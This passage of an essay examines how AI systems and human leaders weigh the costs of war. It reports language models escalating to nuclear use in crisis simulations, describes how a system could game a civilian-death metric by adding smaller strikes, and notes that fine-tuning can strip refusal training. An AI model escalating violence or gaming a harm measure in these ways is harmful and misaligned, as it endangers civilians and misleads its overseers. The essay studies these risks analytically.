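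However, the score and the roles don't explain everything, because models with the same instructions behaved differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. When GPT-5.2 did use nuclear weapons, it tried to limit strikes to military targets and avoid population centres. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training in which people rated the model's answers.

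The restraint weakened under pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some involving threats to the country's survival, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. But a model that seems to weigh deaths heavily in an open-ended crisis may weigh them much less when it is about to lose.

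League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results when they had AI players act out a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

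Escalation was therefore not the default in these games. An explicit goal may have caused escalation, just as a reward for winning would in the earlier example. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't identify the cause. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the effect of the goal from that of the list.

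Jensen and colleagues provide some evidence that giving models a list of options is not enough to cause frequent nuclear use. The models they tested also chose from a list, but they answered single questions about a crisis and had no score to improve. They threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 per cent of responses, depending on the model, and chose to use them in less than 2 per cent. However, if each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games with 30 decisions would include it. That is still far below Payne's 95 per cent, but the gap could also be due to the studies' different scenarios and mostly different models.

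The same model often gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some of its answers and something less drastic in others. A leader who consulted it only once could not tell that its advice varied.

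### How to measure an AI system's bias

None of these experiments measures political bias, because none establishes how much a model values a country's gains relative to its losses. Chupilkin's comes closest, but it adds deaths to the scenario, so the war's total harm changes along with who suffers it. A better test would keep the total harm fixed and change only who suffers it.

Jackson and Morelli's model suggests how to design one. Researchers could describe the two countries worth 100 to a model, explain that on average a war would win its country 20 and lose it 30, and ask for the smallest payment, t, it would accept to keep the peace. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the model's bias:

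B = 30 / (20 − t)

A model that would pay up to 10 for peace (t = −10) has a bias of 1, and one that demands 5 to keep the peace has a bias of 2.

The researchers would then change who bears the loss of 30 while keeping the number of deaths and the financial damage the same. In one version the whole population would share the loss equally, and in others it would fall on a poor province, on the leader's family and allies, or on the computers that run the model. If the model would pay 10 for peace when everyone shares the loss, but would demand 5 to keep the peace when the poor province bears it all, its bias has doubled, although the country's total loss is the same. A model might instead object to the unfairness of concentrating the loss on one province and become less willing to fight.

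The researchers should also vary the instructions, telling the model to win, to act as a particular leader or to treat all citizens equally, or giving it no such instruction. This would help separate the priorities that come from training from those that come from the prompt. They would need to run each version many times and compare the results with people's answers, which Jensen and colleagues did not collect.

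A capable model might solve this test as arithmetic and give the unbiased answer, which would not reveal how it behaves in a crisis. A harder version would spread the information over a long game, with casualty reports arriving as the model considers offers from the other side. Armed forces may also use models that behave differently from those available to the public. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy models tuned for military use. Researchers would therefore have to test those models with the instructions and data that officers give them.

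## Making deciders count the costs that others bear

If tests showed that an AI system gave too little weight to a poor province's losses, engineers could try to retrain it. Because nobody can retrain a president, proposals for human leaders try instead to change what a leader stands to lose from a war, or to let people who stand to lose more make the decision.

### Killing one person first

An officer carrying the codes for a nuclear attack follows the American president everywhere. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested putting the codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart instead. The volunteer would carry a butcher's knife, and the president would have to kill him with it to reach the codes. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes Fisher on the reaction. According to Fisher, his friends in the Pentagon were horrified and objected that having to kill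 someone "would distort the President's judgment" and that he might never push the button.

Fisher's plan would require the president to kill a volunteer with a knife before using nuclear weapons. This might improve his judgment if he had been giving too little weight to the deaths he was about to cause. But killing the volunteer would be just as hard whether the attack was going to kill a thousand people or ten million. The plan adds the same personal burden to any nuclear attack and doesn't change how much weight the president gives to other people's deaths. It would discourage a small strike as much as a large one, and once the volunteer was dead it would do nothing to limit the attack. An enemy who thought the president incapable of killing the volunteer might also stop fearing retaliation.

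In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain proposed a more even-handed scheme, in which the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a family member to live in the other. Wellerstein describes the problem Chamberlain was addressing as moral hazard, since leaders may have a bunker to hide in and everyone else is already a hostage. Chamberlain admitted his idea was a gimmick. It would at least bind both sides, as royal marriages once did, but it would also weaken both sides' nuclear threats. Leaders of the country with the stronger conventional army might then feel safer using that army.

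### A national vote on war

In the mid-1930s Louis Ludlow, a congressman from Indiana, proposed a constitutional amendment that would require a majority vote in a national referendum before a declaration of war could take effect, except after an invasion. Waxman (2019), in *Remembering the Ludlow Amendment*, explains that Ludlow and many others blamed a jingoistic press and arms manufacturers for taking the country into the First World War at the public's expense. Polls found that three quarters of Americans favoured the amendment. Support rose further in December 1937, after Japanese aircraft bombed an American gunboat in China and many people wanted American forces to leave.

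On 10 January 1938, the House voted 209 to 188 against taking the proposal out of committee. The 188 votes were far short of the two-thirds majority an amendment needs, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out.

President Franklin Roosevelt lobbied against the proposed amendment requiring a national vote before war. He argued in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House on a Proposed Referendum* that it would encourage other countries to violate American rights, and so make war more likely. The bargaining model partly supports this argument. A rival may demand more from a president who has to win a national vote before he can fight, and may misjudge how the vote would go. The objection is weaker for a country that only wants to defend its own territory, because the amendment made an exception for invasion.

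A referendum also gives the decision to the median voter, which removes political bias only if that voter bears a typical share of the costs. In the earlier example of three districts, the two sheltered ones would have outvoted the one that suffered most of the deaths. Ludlow's original text would have partly addressed this by spreading a war's economic costs and capping the arms industry's profits, but he soon dropped that provision. His amendment covered only declarations of war. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and presidents have sent troops to fight in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without a declaration.

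### Drafts and taxes that start with a war

Charles Rangel, a New York congressman and Korean War veteran, tried to make the public share the burden of any war that Congress approved. His 2003 bill would have required two years of military or civilian service from men and women aged 18 to 26. According to American Diplomacy (2003), he wanted decision-makers to "more readily feel the pain" of a vote for war. The House rejected a similar bill 402 to 2 in 2004, Fox News reported.

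The usual objection to a draft is that the military does not need one, and that a volunteer force is fair and respects personal freedom, as the Hoover Institution's *The Injustice Of The Draft* puts it. A draft meant to restrain politicians also endangers young people to influence those politicians, and if they go to war anyway, the conscripts have to fight. The evidence on whether conscription restrains governments is mixed.

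Charles Rangel argued that everyone needs a real stake in the decision to go to war (*Charles Rangel Calls for War Tax, Reinstating the Draft*, 2014). The next year he introduced two bills. One would have restarted the draft whenever Congress authorised force or declared war (LegiScan, *US HB1509*, 2015). The other would have imposed a war tax whenever Congress authorised force (Washington Examiner, *This Democratic congressman wants to bring back the draft*).

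A president who fought without asking Congress, as Obama did in Libya, would have triggered neither bill. The bills would therefore have given both presidents and Congress another reason to avoid a vote. A tax that took effect once military spending on an operation passed a certain limit would be harder to avoid.

Congress has also considered taxes for particular wars. In November 2009, eleven House Democrats introduced the *Share the Sacrifice Act of 2010*, a temporary surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times (2009) agreed that it was irresponsible to keep leaving the cost to future generations, but opposed the surtax because enough tax increases were already on the way. Legislators could make a similar argument in almost any year. In July 2026, House Republicans proposed a budget resolution with money for the Iran war but no offsets, according to Fortune (2026).

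*How to Make the Rich and Corporations Pay for This Unpopular War* (Ettlinger, 2026) notes that the Pentagon said it needed over $200 billion for that war. Taxing the rich would spare later taxpayers from paying for it, but in the experiments described earlier, such taxes did not reduce Americans' support for a war. A tax meant to make voters hesitate has to fall on most of them, which makes it harder to pass.

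### Writing other people's losses into an AI system's objective

A government that relied on an AI system could include the costs of war in the system's objective, instead of finding a way to make the decider suffer them. The system would add up the expected gains from a war and subtract the deaths and injuries of soldiers and civilians, the destroyed homes and the debt.

Even if a system gave gains and losses the same weight, its decisions would depend on its estimates of them. In the earlier example of an even contest between two countries worth 100, a system that underestimated the losses by more than a third would attack, just as a leader with a bias above 1.5 would. Auditors would miss this error if they checked only the system's objective.

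Someone also has to decide how to weigh lives against money or territory. Suppose a war would bring in $12 billion and kill 2,000 people. If the system's objective counts each death as a $10 million loss, the total loss is $20 billion and the system keeps the peace. At $5 million per death, the total is $10 billion and it attacks. If the designers valued each life by the person's expected earnings, deaths in poor towns would count for less, and the system would have a reason to recruit its soldiers there.

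A system may also find ways to improve its score without reducing the harm. Drinkall compared language models partly by the average number of civilian deaths they could expect per strike on civilian or dual-use targets, which was 28.4 for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. This average is reasonable for comparing models but would be a poor training target. A system planning one strike that would kill 30 civilians could add ten strikes killing 5 each. The average would fall from 30 to about 7, but the total would rise from 30 to 80.

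Counting total deaths would prevent that trick. But if the total included only confirmed deaths, the system would do better by bombing places where nobody was recording deaths. If the total included only immediate deaths, destroying a water supply would look almost harmless.

### Stating who would pay before giving advice

A government could instead require its AI adviser to estimate who would bear which costs before recommending anything. In the case of the three districts, a legislator could see from the estimate that the country would lose more from the war than it gained, and that two districts would profit at the third's expense.

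Such an estimate might change some minds, since telling Americans about unequal casualties in Iraq made them somewhat more likely to call the war a mistake. But a leader who doesn't care about the third district can read the estimate and attack anyway. The estimate is more useful if that district's representatives see it too, but governments planning a war have good reasons to keep such documents secret.

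Officials could also rerun the system until it gave an estimate they liked, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose Congress would accept a war only if the estimate of deaths were low, and the system gives a low estimate one time in five. An official who ran it ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one low estimate. A separate office could prevent this by running the system itself and keeping every result. Checking the estimates against reality is harder, because major wars are rare and nobody learns how many people would have died in the rejected ones.

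### Training agents to value what others receive

Researchers have tried to train AI agents to care about one another's results directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics and used it to change the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error:

utility = own reward − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far others are behind)

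Each of the two gaps is an average over all the other agents, and any agent to which the gap doesn't apply counts as zero. The researchers compare α to envy and β to guilt. If an agent had 10 points, its only rival had 4, and its guilt weight was 0.5, it would value its result at 7.

They tested the agents in two games for groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many. Ordinary agents did badly in both. In Cleanup, groups of guilty agents gathered plenty of apples after two members settled into doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, envy worked better than guilt, and one envious agent in five was enough. It fined agents that took too many apples, losing 1 point per fine while the fined agent lost 50. The group's harvest became sustainable,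 but the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

The timing of the penalty seems to have mattered. An agent incurred the guilt or envy penalty as soon as the inequality appeared, long before the apples ran out, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty. A leader may also enjoy a victory years before the country pays off the war debt, so an early penalty might help with leaders too.

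It would be dangerous to give envy to a system that decides on war. Suppose a country worth 100 could attack a neighbour worth 150, losing 10 and destroying 30 of the neighbour's wealth without taking any of it. The attack would narrow the gap from 50 to 30. A system with an envy weight above 0.5 would attack, because narrowing the gap by 20 would count for more than losing 10. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with a weight of 5. In the bargaining model, the pleasure of seeing a richer rival suffer is a private benefit from war.

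Guilt carries no such danger, but Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". These agents cooperated successfully only when most of the group was guilty. Later experiments had similar problems. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) arranged agents in networks and had some of them care about their neighbours. Usually at least one of the best-connected agents, which had the most neighbours to care about, ended up with the least. The most selfish agents took too much in Harvest and left the cleaning to others in Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combined altruism with a preference for fairness. Altruism led agents to contribute, and fairness made their behaviour more mutual. An altruistic negotiator might need a similar sense of fairness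 to avoid being exploited.

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' rewards, which is impossible between countries. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn what earned it rewards, watch what happened to the others and estimate what it would have received in their place. In the game Cleanup, inequity-averse agents trained this way produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

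Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. In another game, they got agents to take turns at the burdensome job by giving each a running record of who had done well in earlier rounds. A war that benefits a country on average can also leave one community with most of the dead, and a record of past wars might help spread the burden of the next one more evenly.

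Imagining oneself in another's place works well when all the agents want the same thing, as they do in these games, where everyone wants apples, but it may fail badly when the agents differ. For example, an AI system with backup copies elsewhere might estimate the harm of bombing a city by what it would lose there itself, which could be a few computers. The games also contain no treaties or deaths, so they show that training can change how agents treat one another, but not that the change would last through a war.

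### Leaving the choice to people who are exposed

A government could use AI only for advice and leave the decision to people who would share the losses. For instance, it could give a veto to legislators with close relatives in the forces, or to representatives of the region most likely to come under attack. The votes of American legislators with draft-age sons suggest that having a personal stake would affect the decision.

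But people exposed to one cost of war may try to avoid it by increasing another. Soldiers' parents might prefer bombing to a ground attack that would kill fewer foreign civilians. Residents of a city within range of enemy missiles might want to destroy those missiles first, even at the risk of starting a war. Exposed people may also give their own losses too much weight and accept a settlement that is bad for the country. And if an AI system lists the options and estimates the odds, its priorities will influence the choice even if people make the final decision.

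Laws that reserve the decision to go to war for people must also cover wars fought by machines. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no service members and be over in a day. When a system has to respond to an attack within seconds, the people who would bear the costs of war can only set its rules in advance, such as the level of confidence required before it fires.

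### Whose costs count

Even if all of these measures worked perfectly for a country's own citizens, its leaders could still ignore harm to foreign civilians. Jackson and Morelli's unbiased leader, who has a bias of 1, counts every loss to his own country and none to the rival. Suppose one way of fighting would kill 100 of his soldiers and 50 foreign civilians, and another would kill 90 of his soldiers and 5,000 foreign civilians. If the two are otherwise equal, he chooses the second. He still counts as unbiased under their definition, though the laws of war may forbid his choice.

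An AI system could also count foreign losses, but its own country may get a worse deal if the other side does not do the same. In the earlier contest between countries A and B over a prize worth 1, with even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each, an agent that counts only A's costs rejects anything less than 0.4. If it also counts B's costs, it values war at 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3 and will accept 0.3. B can then demand up to 0.7 of the prize instead of 0.6. The wider bargaining range makes war less likely, but A's citizens may lose a tenth of the prize.

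If the agent also valued B's share of the territory, it would care less about which country got more and would accept even less for A.

| What A's agent counts | Least share it will accept for A |
|---|---|
| A's gains and costs | 0.4 |
| The same, plus B's costs of war | 0.3 |
| The same as the top row, plus half of B's gains and costs | 0.2 |
| The same as the top row, plus two thirds of B's gains and costs | 0 |

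B's leader could get the agent to concede more by putting his own people in danger. If he doubled what a war would cost B by moving his weapons into crowded cities, an agent that counted those costs in full would accept 0.2 instead of 0.3. This tactic would frighten a leader who cared about his citizens, but one with a cost weight of zero would lose nothing by it. The agent's concern for foreign civilians would therefore most help the leaders who cared least about them.

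A could limit the damage by having its agent count foreign lives when choosing how to fight, but not when deciding which settlements to accept. The agent would still hold out for 0.4. But a gentler war would frighten B less. If the war cost B only 0.05, B would concede at most 0.55 to A instead of 0.6. B could still hide its weapons among civilians to reduce A's chance of winning.

### Why countries may choose biased agents

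A country whose agent counts the costs that others bear could therefore lose out to a rival with an ordinary agent. A country with an ordinary agent could in turn lose out to one whose agent is biased toward war, as in Jackson and Morelli's model. A country gets the best terms when its agent's bias is just short of what would cause a war. Voters can hardly choose a politician with exactly that much bias, but engineers might come much closer with an AI negotiator. A government that wanted good terms would have a reason to build such a negotiator and show it to its rivals.

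The disadvantage disappears if both countries' agents count both sides' costs. A's agent will then accept as little as 0.3, and B's will concede as much as 0.7. Neither country has a better bargaining position than before, but the bargaining range is twice as wide. The countries could also cope with more uncertainty about A's chance of winning. In the earlier example, an arbitrator could guarantee peace if that chance lay within a known band up to 40 percentage points wide, and with these agents the band could be up to 80 points wide. A peaceful split would also remain possible with a first-strike advantage of up to 40 points instead of 20.

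Either country could still gain by openly going back to an ordinary agent, because its rival would then have to offer it at least 0.4. Going back secretly would be worse for both, because the rival might keep offering 0.3, and the ordinary agent would reject this and fight. So even a country that didn't intend to cheat would want its rival to be able to check its agent.

### Checking an AI system's priorities

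Patell and Guest consider a related problem. If the United States seems likely to develop powerful AI first, its rivals might start a war to prevent that, unless it can convince them that it won't use the AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. An agreement to count foreign deaths could use the same method.

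However, a published document is weak evidence of what a system will do, because developers can't yet reliably make models follow such documents. Inspectors would have to test the system itself, check that the army was using the version they tested, and rule out a more aggressive version in a secret data centre. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests. AI systems also help build their successors, so inspectors would have to start again with each new version.

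Inspection could also reveal too much. A rival that could read an agent's priorities might work out the least the agent would accept and offer exactly that. Both sides would also want to protect their military secrets. The agreement would be easier to sign if inspectors could confirm that the agent gave foreign deaths at least a minimum weight, without learning anything else about its objective.

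Sacrifices meant to prove good intentions are a poor substitute for inspection. In many disputes, a country can show that it means what it says by making a sacrifice that a dishonest country would find too great. Patell and Guest argue that this fails when a country is about to gain overwhelming power, because a country that planned to abuse that power would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm, and so would make the same sacrifice.

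A deposit that a country loses if it breaks its word works better. In the example, going back to an ordinary agent gains a country at most 0.1 of the prize. A deposit worth more than 0.1 would remove the temptation if inspectors were certain to notice the switch, and one worth more than 0.2 would be enough if they noticed half the time. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its commitment.

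But AI could make a country so rich that it no longer cared about the deposit, or so powerful that it could take the chips back by force. Leaders may also change their minds, and they can't prove what their successors will want. Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure that one country will gain such an advantage or would abuse it. Those rivals may need only a little reassurance to decide against war, and partial inspections, public rules and deposits might together provide it.
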